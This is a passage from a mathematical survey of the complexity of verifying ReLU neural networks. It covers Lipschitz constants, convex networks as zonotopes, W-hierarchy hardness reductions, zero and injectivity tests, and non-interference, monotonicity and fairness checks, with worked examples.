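Sₖ is a tent of height 1 with slopes ±2ⁿ⁺¹ on each interval whose assignment makes the variable true, and 0 on every other interval. Replacing the inner maximum with max(0, 1 − 2·Tₙ₋ₖ(x)) gives the corresponding function for the negated variable.

All these tents have the same shape, so the maximum of two literal values is again either the full tent or 0, and it represents the clause "one literal or the other". The output F is the sum of the clause values. On an interval whose assignment satisfies q clauses, F is q times the tent, with slopes ±q·2ⁿ⁺¹. The Lipschitz constant on [0, 1] is therefore 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

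For n = 2, take the clauses "a or b", "not-a or b" and "not-a or not-b", with S₁ for a and S₂ for b:

| Interval | a | b | Satisfied clauses | Steepest slope of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | false | false | 2 | 16 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | true | false | 2 | 16 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | true | true | 2 | 16 |
| 3/4 to 1 | false | true | 3 | 24 |

Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates MAX-2SAT within a factor below 22/21 unless P = NP, and the same bound now holds for the Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues define F only on [0, 1]. Using two more ReLU nodes to limit the input to this interval makes the result apply to the global constant.

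The bound 22/21 is far from the best possible. Froese and colleagues prove that no approximation factor is achievable for networks with one input and unbounded depth. Adding one node on top of F shows this, because max(0, F(x) − (t − 1)) is nonzero for some x exactly if some assignment satisfies at least t clauses, which is NP-complete to decide. In the example with t = 3, this function is 0 up to x = 3/4 and has a spike of height 1 at x = 7/8.

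Li and colleagues needed the one-input case for control theory, where some controllers choose each action by solving a quadratic program that depends on the current state. They show that the solution of such a program can reproduce any ReLU network, so the sensitivity of these controllers is also hard to approximate, even when the state is a single number.

### Convex networks and zonotopes

The networks in all these proofs subtract some ReLU terms from others. A convex network with one hidden layer only adds them:

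f(x) = max(0, a₁·x) + … + max(0, aₙ·x).

Here d is the number of inputs and each aᵣ is a vector with d coordinates. We can move a positive output weight inside the maximum, so leaving out the weights loses no generality. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant, because every gradient is still the sum of the vectors aᵣ of the active nodes, and far from the origin the biases are too small to change which nodes are active.

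Convexity makes it easy to find the minimum of a network, but the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over gradients. To describe it geometrically, let Z be the set of all points

λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ with each λᵣ between 0 and 1.

Such a set is called a zonotope. It is a sum of line segments, one from 0 to each aᵣ. Since max(0, aᵣ·x) is the largest value of λᵣ(aᵣ·x), f(x) is the largest value of z·x over all z in Z.

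The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest dual norm of a point in Z. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove this for d₂ in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, and the gradient lemma extends it to the other distances. On each full-dimensional linear region, the point z that attains the maximum defining f is a corner of Z and equals the gradient of f there. Every corner is the gradient on some such region. A norm is convex, so it reaches its maximum over Z at a corner.

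Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂).

The three vectors are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 4), and Z is a hexagon:

| Corner | Active nodes | Dual norm for d₁ | for d₂ | for d∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | second | 2 | √5 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | first, second | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | all | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 5) | first, third | 5 | √26 | 6 |
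| (−1, 4) | third | 4 | √17 | 5 |

The Lipschitz constants are 5, √26 ≈ 5.10 and 7. The corner (1, 5) gives the first two, and the corner (3, 4) gives the third, for d∞. The other two subsets have sums (2, 1) and (1, 3), which lie inside the hexagon and correspond to activation patterns that never occur.

### How the distance changes the problem

For d₁ we need the largest absolute value of any coordinate in Z. A coordinate is largest when we add exactly the vectors in which it is positive, and smallest when we add exactly those in which it is negative. In the example, the second coordinate reaches 1 + 4 = 5. Finding both extremes for all d coordinates takes 2d sums, so we can compute the exact constant in polynomial time.

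For d∞ we need the largest sum of absolute values, |z₁| + … + |z_d|, over the points z of Z. For each z, the sum equals the largest value of c·z over the 2ᵈ vectors c whose entries are 1 or −1. For each c, c·z is largest over Z when z is the sum of the vectors aᵣ with c·aᵣ > 0. With c = (1, 1), the example gives 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. Checking every c takes 2ᵈ times a polynomial number of steps, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, d. It remains NP-hard without a limit on d, because the network for the largest cut of a graph is convex.

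Froese and colleagues extend both algorithms to convex networks of any depth, whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative. The set of gradients of such a network is not always a zonotope, but by a theorem of Hertrich and Loho it is the projection of a polytope with polynomially many inequalities. The algorithms therefore solve one linear program for each direction instead of computing the simple sums.

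The d₂ ball is round, so no finite list of directions gives the exact answer for every zonotope. One can instead list the corners of Z, which number at most about n^(d−1), but this is not a fixed-parameter algorithm. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no such algorithm exists unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable. Deciding whether the constant for d₂ is at least a given number is NP-complete, and W[1]-hard with respect to d.

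Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that computing the constant is W[1]-hard for every fixed rational p with 1 < p < ∞, where the distance is the p-th root of Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ. Papers about zonotopes use the exponent q of the dual norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so their "polynomial for L∞" is the easy case d₁ here. According to Das and colleagues, Cao, Qi and Wang independently proved hardness for the same range of p, and an AI pipeline produced another proof for the Euclidean case.

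The complexity also depends on how the polytope is described. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) studies polytopes given by inequalities, for which maximising the sum of absolute values is also fixed-parameter tractable. Its hardness proofs for other norms do not carry over to zonotopes, because a zonotope with few segments can require exponentially many inequalities.

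### Forcing a single choice

A proof of W[1]-hardness must encode a search through a large graph in a network with few inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana start from a small pattern graph with k vertices, each with three neighbours, and a large host graph whose vertices are divided into k groups. The problem is to choose one host vertex from each group so that every edge of the pattern corresponds to an edge of the host graph.

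The reduction has to choose exactly one candidate from each of several lists. But a zonotope allows any subset of its vectors, so nothing seems to prevent several choices at once. To enforce a single choice, the proof uses the points

u(t) = ((1 − t²)/(1 + t²), 2t/(1 + t²)), for t = 1, 2, 3, …,

which have rational coordinates and lie on a circle of radius 1. For a list of m candidates, take the polygon with corners ±M·u(1), …, ±M·u(m), where M is a large number. Half of its edges, used as vectors, generate the whole polygon from the starting corner M·u(1). There are 2ᵐ subsets of these m vectors, but only 2m of them lead to a corner at distance M from the centre. Any other subset loses at least a fraction 1/(6(m² + 1)²) of the squared distance. Maximising the distance therefore selects a single candidate, up to sign.

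The construction adds a label to each corner, in extra coordinates, before computing the edge vectors, so a sum that ends at corner j has the label of candidate j. For each pattern vertex and each pattern edge incident to it, the two corresponding lists share a pair of coordinates. In these coordinates, the chosen host vertex and the chosen host edge each add a unit vector that identifies a host vertex. The sum of the two vectors has squared length 4 if they are equal and less otherwise, so the largest squared norm reaches a certain threshold T exactly when the choices can all be made consistent.

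The network has 11k + 1 inputs, however large the host graph is. Each weight vector has at most nine nonzero entries, so sparse weights do not make the problem easier.

### Accuracy and the number of inputs

Approximation is much easier for convex networks because their terms cannot cancel. For d₂, choose a finite set of directions such that every unit vector is within distance ρ of one of them, where ρ² ≤ 2ε/(1 + ε). For each direction u, add the vectors with u·aᵣ > 0, and keep the longest sum. If z is the longest vector in Z, with length A, then some u satisfies

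u·z ≥ A·(1 − ρ²/2) ≥ A/(1 + ε).

The sum for this u has length at least u·z, so the result is within a factor 1 + ε of the constant. In the example, the direction (0, 1) alone gives the best corner, (1, 5). The number of directions grows like (1/ε)^O(d), so for each fixed ε this is a fixed-parameter algorithm.

The exponent of 1/ε has to depend on d. In the reduction of Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, the largest squared norm is T for a yes-instance and at most T − δ for a no-instance, where T and 1/δ are both polynomial in the size of the graphs. An approximation with ε = δ/(16T) can distinguish the two cases. A deterministic algorithm with running time g(d) times a polynomial in the input length and 1/ε would therefore solve a W[1]-hard problem in fixed-parameter time. An error of 1% is feasible when d is small, but each further gain in accuracy increases the running time more in higher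 dimensions.

Das and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang give a deterministic algorithm whose running time includes a factor of about ε^(−(d−1)/2), where ε is the accuracy and d is the number of inputs. With 11 inputs, halving ε therefore multiplies the running time by roughly 32. Cao and colleagues also rule out a dependence of (1/ε)^o(d), assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's hardness result assumes only that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

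Froese and colleagues describe a randomised method that works for every norm. It replaces the n segments of the zonotope with about d·log d/ε² new ones, which change its size in any direction by a factor of at most 1 + ε, and then lists the corners of the new zonotope. An earlier sampling algorithm by Shenmaier has a better worst-case running time, about (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ times a polynomial, but Froese and colleagues suggest that theirs may be faster in practice.

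If d is large, even 2ᵈ steps are too many. For convex networks of any depth, the constant for d₁ gives a crude estimate of the other two constants in polynomial time. It is never larger than either of them, and multiplying it by √d gives an upper bound for the d₂ constant, while multiplying it by d gives one for the d∞ constant. In the example, these bounds are 5√2 ≈ 7.07 and 10, and the exact values are 5.10 and 7.

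For networks with one hidden layer, semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to matrices, gives better approximations. A theorem of Nesterov from 1998 yields a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 for d₂, and an algorithm by Alon and Naor yields a factor below 1.79 for d∞, both independent of d. Håstad proved that approximating the largest cut within a factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. Applied to the cut network, this result implies that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor below 17/16 for d∞ or below √(17/16) ≈ 1.03 for d₂, where the constant is the square root of the cut size.

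A related algorithm covers other ways of measuring distance. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another amounts to maximising a norm determined by the outer zonotope over the inner one. Eisenbrand, Skorupinski and Rothvoss (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, approximate this problem within a factor of order √(d/log d). They first reached √d/(log d)^(1/4), then used ChatGPT to develop the improved algorithm.

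## Networks with few inputs or few layers

In most of the hardness proofs so far, a larger formula or graph leads to a network with more inputs or more layers. If both numbers stay below a fixed limit, global robustness, interval verification, equivalence and the Lipschitz constant are all in P, because the network has only polynomially many linear regions and an algorithm can go through them one by one. The exponent of this polynomial grows with the number of inputs and layers. Better algorithms avoid this growth for some of the problems, but almost certainly don't exist for others.

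### Listing the linear regions

A node in the first hidden layer changes its state along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. With d inputs, n hyperplanes cut the input space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

parts, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d, this sum grows like nᵈ. On each part the weighted sums of the second layer are affine, so the second layer again cuts the part along hyperplanes, into at most the same number of pieces. A network with h hidden layers of n nodes therefore has at most on the order of n^(hd) full-dimensional linear regions.

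Froese and colleagues turn this count into an algorithm that works through the layers in order. For each region, it stores the inequalities that define the region and the affine functions that give the next layer's weighted sums there. It then lists the parts of the space cut out by the next layer's hyperplanes, and solves a linear program for each part to test whether its overlap with the region is full-dimensional. The running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the length of the instance.

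Adding a ReLU node on top of the example network N(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) gives max(0, N(x)), a small network with two hidden layers. The first layer produces four regions. N is 0 where both first-layer nodes are inactive, positive where only the first is active and negative where only the second is active, so the new node splits none of these three regions. Where both are active, N equals −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, which is positive at (1, 0.9) and negative at (2, 0). The new node splits this region in two, so the network has five full-dimensional regions.

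With two inputs and ten nodes in each layer, the bound is 56 regions for one hidden layer and 56² = 3,136 for two, where there are about a million conceivable activation patterns. The collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes. Their bound is about 1.8 · 10³⁸ regions, far below the 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 · 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns but still too many to check in practice.

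Given the list of regions, the algorithm solves one linear program per region and output inequality for interval verification, and compares the dual norms of the gradients for the Lipschitz constant. Global robustness concerns two inputs that may lie in different regions, so the algorithm has to check pairs of regions, which doubles the exponent to 2hd. For ε = ∞ and a single output, it doesn't need to check pairs, because the largest output difference is the maximum of N minus its minimum.

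### A clique problem with one input per colour

The exponent in a fixed-parameter algorithm's running time must not depend on d. A reduction that rules out such an algorithm must fit a large graph into a network with few inputs. Froese and colleagues reduce from multicoloured clique, which is W[1]-hard with respect to k. Given a graph whose vertices have k colours, the problem is to decide whether one can choose a vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are adjacent.

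The network f has one hidden layer and one input x_c for each colour c. Each vertex has a positive integer code, and setting x_c to a vertex's code selects that vertex. Two kinds of terms check the selection, and each term uses three hidden nodes.

For each vertex of colour c with code ω, the network adds a spike in z = x_c − ω:

8·max(0, z + 1/8) − 16·max(0, z) + 8·max(0, z − 1/8).

This is 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For each edge between a vertex of colour r with code ω and a vertex of colour s with code ω′, it adds a stripe in z = x_r + x_s − (ω + ω′):

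4·max(0, z + 1/4) − 8·max(0, z) + 4·max(0, z − 1/4).

The stripe is 1 where the two inputs add up to the sum of the codes, and falls to 0 where their total is off by 1/4.

A stripe depends only on the sum of two inputs, so different pairs of vertices need different sums. If the red vertices had codes 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would also make 2 and 3 look adjacent, because both pairs add up to 5. The codes therefore come from a Sidon set, a set of integers whose pairwise sums are all different. One can build such a set greedily by adding the smallest integer that creates no repeated sum, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, .... The codes grow at most like the cube of the number of vertices, so they stay short.

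For any input, at most one spike per colour and one stripe per pair of colours is positive, and none exceeds 1. The output is therefore at most

T = k + k(k − 1)/2.

If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, the network outputs T on the codes of those vertices. Conversely, if some output is above T − 1, then every colour has a positive spike and every pair of colours has a positive stripe. Each input is therefore within 1/8 of the code of a vertex, which we call selected, and each sum of two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of the two selected codes. All other code sums are at least 1 away from that sum, so the positive stripe must belong to an edge between the two selected vertices. This holds for every pair, so the selected vertices form a clique. Hence, if there is no such clique, all outputs are at most T − 1.

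#### Three colours

If k = 3, then T = 3 + 3 = 6. Let the red vertices have codes 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. Let the edges be 1–4, 1–13, 4–13, 2–8 and 8–21. The network then has three inputs and 3 · (6 + 5) = 33 hidden nodes.

| Input | Sum of spikes | Sum of stripes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 13) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 8, 21) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (1.05, 4, 13) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
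| (3.5, 6.5, 10.5) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vertices 1, 4 and 13 form a clique, but 2, 8 and 21 do not, because the edge 2–21 is missing. The fourth input combines the sums of three edges that do not form a triangle. It satisfies all three pairs of colours but selects no vertices, so the spikes are 0. If we delete the edge 4–13, no input gives more than 5.

The function f − (T − 1) is positive somewhere if and only if the graph has a coloured clique. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output for some input is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. The problem remains hard even if each hidden node has at most two nonzero input weights and all the numbers are polynomially bounded, because f meets both restrictions.

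### Global robustness and the Lipschitz constant with one hidden layer

The same network can be used to prove that deciding global robustness is hard, because its smallest output is 0. Let ε = ∞ and δ = T − 1/2. If the graph has a coloured clique, two outputs differ by T, which exceeds δ, so f is not globally robust. If it has none, all outputs lie between 0 and T − 1, so f is globally robust.

The reduction also works for finite ε. Adding 1/8 to every input at the codes of a clique increases each sum of two inputs by 1/4, so all the spikes and stripes drop to 0. In the example, the output is 6 at (1, 4, 13) and 0 at (1.125, 4.125, 13.125). The reduction is therefore correct with threshold δ = T − 1/2 for every ε ≥ 1/8 under d∞, and rescaling the inputs extends this to smaller ε. Global robustness is thus coNP-complete and coW[1]-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Rescaling the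 output as well extends both results to every fixed δ > 0, but not to δ = 0, for which the problem is in P for such networks.

For the Lipschitz constant, Froese and colleagues add an input y that moves all the other inputs at once:

g(x, y) = f(x₁ + Ty, …, x_k + Ty).

A spike depends on one input and has slope 8 or −8 where it is positive, so it contributes at most 8T to the derivative with respect to y. A stripe has slope 4 or −4 but depends on two inputs, so it also contributes at most 8T. If the graph has a coloured clique, we can set each x_c to 1/16 below its code and y to 0. All T positive terms are then rising, and the derivative with respect to y is 8T². The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 8T² for d₁, d₂ and d∞, because no entry of the gradient exceeds its dual norm.

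If there is no coloured clique, at most T − 1 terms are positive on any linear region. Their contributions to the y entry add up to at most 8T(T − 1). Each term also contributes at most 8 in total to the other entries, so the sum of the absolute values of all entries is at most

8(T − 1)(T + 1) = 8T² − 8.

This bounds all three dual norms. For k = 3, the Lipschitz constant is at least 288 with a clique and at most 280 without one, so checking whether it is at most 284 determines whether there is a clique. The factor T separates the two cases by making the y entry, which counts all the terms, outweigh the others. The negative output weights also matter, since the constant for d₁ is easy to compute for convex networks.

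### A fast zero test for one hidden layer

The zero test can still be solved in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) gave an algorithm for networks without biases in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, and Stargalla and colleagues extended it to networks with biases.

A node with output weight a and weighted sum z(x) adds a kink to the function along the hyperplane z(x) = 0. Only nodes with the same hyperplane can cancel this kink, so the algorithm first sorts the nodes into groups that share a hyperplane. Within a group, every weighted sum is a multiple cᵢ·z of a single affine function z. Since max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z, the whole group contributes an affine function plus

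(Σ aᵢ·|cᵢ|)·max(0, z).

The network computes an affine function if and only if this coefficient is 0 for every group. An affine function is 0 everywhere if and only if it is 0 at the origin and at the d unit vectors, so evaluating the network at these d + 1 points completes the test.

As an example, consider

max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) − 2·max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 2·max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 1) − 2.

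The first two nodes share the line x₁ = x₂, whose coefficient is 2 − 2 = 0. The other two share the line x₁ = x₂ + 1, whose coefficient is −2 + 2 = 0. The function is therefore affine, and it equals 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is 0 everywhere. For the running example N, the two lines have coefficients 1 and −2, so N is not affine.

Several other problems reduce to this test without another layer. Two networks with one hidden layer are equivalent if their difference is 0 everywhere. Global robustness with δ = 0 and the Lipschitz bound L = 0 both hold exactly if N is constant, that is, if N − N(0) is 0 everywhere. N is bounded exactly if N₀, the network without biases, is 0 everywhere. N computes a convex function exactly if none of the coefficients is negative. However, Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the linear regions exactly is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments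 of a formula, even for one hidden layer.

#### Bounded outputs and outputs that take every value

Whether N takes every real value, like whether it is bounded, depends only on the values of N₀. But N takes every real value only if N₀ is positive at one input and negative at another, and deciding this is NP-complete even with one hidden layer.

Froese and colleagues prove this by removing the biases from f − (T − 1). They add an input y, multiply every bias in the hidden layer by y, and multiply the output bias by |y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y). For y = 1, the new network computes f − (T − 1). Reversing the signs of all inputs does not change its output, because for each spike

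8(z + 1/8) − 16z + 8(z − 1/8) = 0,

and similarly for each stripe. For y = 0, the three nodes of each term cancel and the output is 0. Because a network without biases scales with its input, every other case reduces to y = 1. The new network is therefore positive somewhere exactly if the graph has a coloured clique. It is negative at x = 0, y = 1, so it takes every real value exactly in that case. For this network the zero test finds a nonzero output immediately, but finding a positive one requires finding a clique.

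### What further layers add

A second hidden layer makes it possible to reduce a positivity question to a zero test, as with the previous section's networks max(0, f) and G. Stargalla and colleagues give a similar reduction in which all weights are 0, ±1 or ±2.

With two hidden layers, the zero test, equivalence and boundedness are coNP-complete. Testing whether the network computes a convex function also becomes hard, as does testing whether some network with one hidden layer computes the same function. The same type of construction proves both results, because it produces a network whose output is either 0 everywhere or positive only inside a bounded box. In the second case, the function is not convex, and no network with one hidden layer can compute it, because its kinks end inside the input space, while those of a network with one hidden layer run along entire hyperplanes.

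Additional layers also move the problems up the W hierarchy, because a network can evaluate a Boolean formula layer by layer. For example, two hidden layers are enough to encode the hitting set problem. Given m subsets of {1, …, n}, the task is to choose k numbers so that every subset contains at least one of them. This problem is W[2]-hard with respect to k. The network has k inputs, each representing a chosen number. The first hidden layer supplies a spike for each input and each number. For each subset, the second hidden layer adds up the spikes for its members and caps the sum at 1. The output is the sum of these m values minus m − 1, which is positive only if all of them are positive.

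With the subsets {1, 2}, {2, 3, 5} and {4, 5} and k = 2, the input (2, 4) gives 3 − 2 = 1, so 2 and 4 are a solution. The input (1, 3) misses the last subset and gives 2 − 2 = 0.

More complex formulas alternate between "and" and "or". Each further alternation takes one more hidden layer and leads to a problem one level higher in the hierarchy. Positivity with h hidden layers is therefore W[h]-hard, and Froese and colleagues prove the same for deciding whether the Lipschitz constant exceeds a bound. This also covers global robustness, because the Lipschitz question is a special case of it for the same network. The zero test needs one layer for the extra node on top, so its level is one lower:

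| Does the property hold? | One hidden layer | h ≥ 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero test, equivalence, boundedness | in P | coNP-complete, coW[h−1]-hard |
| Output never above 0 | coNP-complete, coW[1]-hard | coNP-complete, coW[h]-hard |
| Global robustness | coNP-complete, coW[1]-hard | coNP-complete, coW[h]-hard |
| Lipschitz constant at most L | coNP-complete, coW[1]-hard | coNP-complete, coW[h]-hard |

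The parameter is the number of inputs. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is also W[h−1]-hard for h ≥ 2.

### Is enumeration the best possible?

Froese and colleagues show that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, then for each fixed number of layers and every function ρ, no algorithm decides positivity in time ρ(d) · N^{o(d)}, where N is the instance length. Enumeration has an exponent proportional to d, so under the same hypothesis it is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. They leave open whether an exponent of cd with c < 1 is possible.

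The reduction does not depend on this hypothesis. It turns k colours into k inputs, so a network algorithm with a slower-growing exponent would give a clique algorithm with a slower-growing exponent. The same conclusion therefore holds under any assumption that rules out such clique algorithms, including the one about k × k grids that Molter discusses.

Nobody knows whether the levels in the table are exact. For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues show that a violation has a short certificate. When a large box cuts off a linear region, some d + 1 corners of the resulting piece have an average that lies inside the region. Each corner is the intersection of d hyperplanes, so roughly d² node numbers identify the region, instead of one bit per node. This places positivity and the Lipschitz problem in W[P], a class that contains every W[t]. But nobody has proved that positivity with one hidden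 layer is in W[1], or even in W[t] for any t.

### One input and many layers

A network with one input and h hidden layers has at most on the order of nʰ linear regions, so all the problems are in P if h is fixed. If the depth can grow, a single input is enough for NP-hardness. In the previous section, a function with many folds packed all the truth assignments into one interval. Froese and colleagues use a different encoding, which also gives hardness with respect to the number of layers.

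They write the k choices that would otherwise need k inputs as the digits of one number in base n. A pair of ReLU nodes provides a step,

max(0, 2(x − s) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − s)),

which is 0 up to x = s − 1/2 and 1 from x = s on. In base 10 with three digits, the first hidden layer has steps at 100, 200, …, 900. At x = 274, two of them have the value 1, so the first digit is 2. Subtracting 200 leaves 74, from which the next layer reads off 7, and then 4 remains. After k such layers, the digits go into a network that evaluates the formula. Inputs that are not whole numbers may produce meaningless digits, but this does no harm, because the formula network is never positive for any real input if the formula has no solution.

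With one input, positivity is therefore NP-hard, and for every t it is W[t]-hard with respect to the number of layers. Adding another node on top of the network extends this hardness to the zero test and to approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor. Global robustness is also coNP-hard with one input, since for δ = 0 the problem is to decide whether the network computes a constant function.

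Boundedness, in contrast, is in P for one input at any depth. The network without biases satisfies N₀(x) = x·N₀(1) for x ≥ 0 and N₀(x) = −x·N₀(−1) for x ≤ 0, so two evaluations determine it. These evaluations also determine whether N takes every real value. The zero test and boundedness had the same complexity in the table above, but their complexities differ when there is only one input. With two inputs both are hard again, because the second input can take the place of the biases.

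One can also divide the k digits among d inputs, and decoding them then takes about k/d layers. If d is about √k, so is the depth h. An algorithm whose exponent grew like h + d rather than hd would then solve the formula problem with an exponent of about √k instead of k, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Bournez and colleagues prove that reachability remains NP-hard for deep networks with at most four nodes per layer, even if one only has to distinguish networks that reach the target region from those whose outputs all stay a fixed distance away from it.

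### Injectivity

Deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for a single ReLU layer whose node values are the outputs, but for such a layer it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d. The layer is injective exactly if the weight vectors of the active nodes span all d dimensions on every full-dimensional linear region. If they do not on some region, the input can move within that region in some direction without changing the output.

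Froese, Grillo and Skutella search for a region where the active nodes fail to span the space. Their algorithm keeps a list of nodes and considers only inputs at which all of them are active. If at some such input all nodes outside the span of the list are inactive, the layer is not injective. Otherwise, at every such input at least one node outside the span is active, and by Helly's theorem d + 1 of these nodes are enough to guarantee this. The algorithm tries each of them as the next node on the list. Each choice raises the dimension of the span by one, so after at most d choices the list spans the whole space and the branch ends. There are therefore at most (d + 1)ᵈ branches. With three inputs, this is 64, while a layer with 1,000 nodes can have about 167 million linear regions.

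This works because another active node can only help injectivity, so the search never has to determine the whole activation pattern. In a positivity question, an active node can raise or lower the output, so the rest of the pattern matters.

The advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. Given a network f, Froese and colleagues construct a network with one more layer that maps (x, t) to (x, u), where

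u = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, u increases with t, so different values of t give different outputs. If f(x) > 0, u decreases between t = 0 and t = f(x), and both t = −f(x) and t = f(x) give u = −f(x). The new network is therefore injective if and only if f is never positive, so deciding injectivity is coW[h−1]-hard for h ≥ 2 hidden layers.

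## Non-interference, monotonicity and fairness

Injectivity requires every change in the input to change the output, whereas security and fairness often require that changes to certain inputs leave the output unchanged. For example, a secret must not influence what outsiders see, and an applicant's gender must not influence a loan decision. Other requirements allow the output to change in only one direction. In credit scoring and insurance pricing, for example, regulators require that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. In the 2026 paper, Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network meets a requirement is coNP-complete for each of these three kinds.

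### Outputs that ignore secret inputs

A network N with public inputs p and secret inputs s satisfies non-interference if N(p, s) = N(p, s′) for all p, s and s′. Goguen and Meseguer introduced this condition for computer systems in 1982.

Wurm reduces non-interference to equivalence by building two networks that take a public input p and two values of the secret input, s and s′. Both are copies of the original network N, but the first ignores s′ and the second ignores s. They compute the same function if and only if the secret never affects N's output.

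Nonzero weights on a secret input do not show that it matters. In

max(0, p + s) − max(0, −p − s) − max(0, s) + max(0, −s)

all four hidden nodes depend on s, but the output is (p + s) − s = p. With one hidden layer, the zero test from the previous section finds such cancellations in polynomial time, because the difference of the two copies also has one hidden layer.

With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete. If there are no public inputs, non-interference means that N is constant. Wurm uses the earlier 3-SAT network g = max(0, M − (n − 1)), where n is the number of clauses. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere; otherwise it takes both values 0 and 1.

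### Monotonicity in one input

A network is non-decreasing in input i if raising xᵢ, with the other inputs fixed, never lowers an output. For a single output and the whole input space, this holds if and only if the i-th entry of the gradient is at least 0 on every full-dimensional linear region. The example network from the earlier sections has gradients (0, 0), (1, 1), (−2, 2) and (−1, 3), so it is non-decreasing in x₂ but not in x₁. As with the Lipschitz constant, a single activation pattern certifies a violation.

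For the hardness proof, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and considers

max(0, g(z) − t).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is 0 for all z and t. If it is satisfiable, some z has g(z) = 1, and for that z the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1.

Monotonicity is already hard to decide for networks with one hidden layer, where non-interference is easy. In the clique network used for the Lipschitz constant, the derivative of the output with respect to an input y reaches 8T² if the graph has a coloured clique and never exceeds 8T(T − 1) otherwise. Subtracting that network from (8T² − 4)·y gives a network that is non-decreasing in y if and only if the graph has no such clique.

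Monotonicity in one input xᵢ must be defined with the other inputs fixed. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) expresses monotonicity and other global properties in a form that existing verifiers can handle. Its printed formula for monotonicity compares all pairs of input vectors with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, even if their other inputs differ. Two vectors with the same xᵢ satisfy this condition in either order, so their outputs must be equal. The formula therefore also requires the output to depend only on xᵢ.

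### Fairness between similar people

Wurm's version of counterfactual fairness uses an affine map that flips a protected attribute and undoes itself when applied twice, such as t ↦ 1 − t. The network must assign the same class before and after the flip. The hardness proof uses two outputs,

o₁ = 1 and o₂ = max(0, 2 − 2·max(0, g(z) + t − 1)), with t between 0 and 1.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the inner maximum is 0, so o₂ = 2 and the network always predicts class 2. If it is satisfiable, some z has g(z) = 1. For that z, o₂ is 2 when t = 0 and 0 when t = 1, so flipping t changes the class.

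A classifier can meet this condition without being constant, because the flip links each input to only one other. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats people as similar even if their remaining attributes differ slightly, for example if their ages differ by a few years. Under this definition, if the inputs fill a box and every similar pair must receive the same class, only a constant classifier is fair, as with global robustness.

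The 2012 definition of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues avoids this by requiring that the outputs for two people differ by at most the distance between the people, under a measure suited to the task. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1. For the distance maxᵢ wᵢ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| with positive weights wᵢ, multiplying each input by its weight turns the Lipschitz condition into the usual one for d∞. A network with one output satisfies it if Σᵢ |aᵢ|/wᵢ ≤ 1 for the gradient a of every full-dimensional region. With weights 4 and 6, the example network gives the sums 0, 5/12, 5/6 and 3/4, so it is fair for this distance.

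A protected attribute should have weight 0, because it should not make two people count as less similar. Two people who differ only in that attribute are then at distance 0 and must receive identical outputs, so individual fairness includes non-interference for that attribute.

### Rules extracted from a network

Rule-extraction algorithms try to explain a network through statements such as "if x₁ is between 1 and 2, the first output is at least 1". Many of these algorithms rely on sampling or approximation, so a rule they produce may be false. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies four kinds:

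| Kind of rule | Form |
|---|---|
| Propositional | "if … then …", with bounds on single inputs and outputs joined by "and", "or" and "not" |
| Oblique | the same, with arbitrary linear inequalities |
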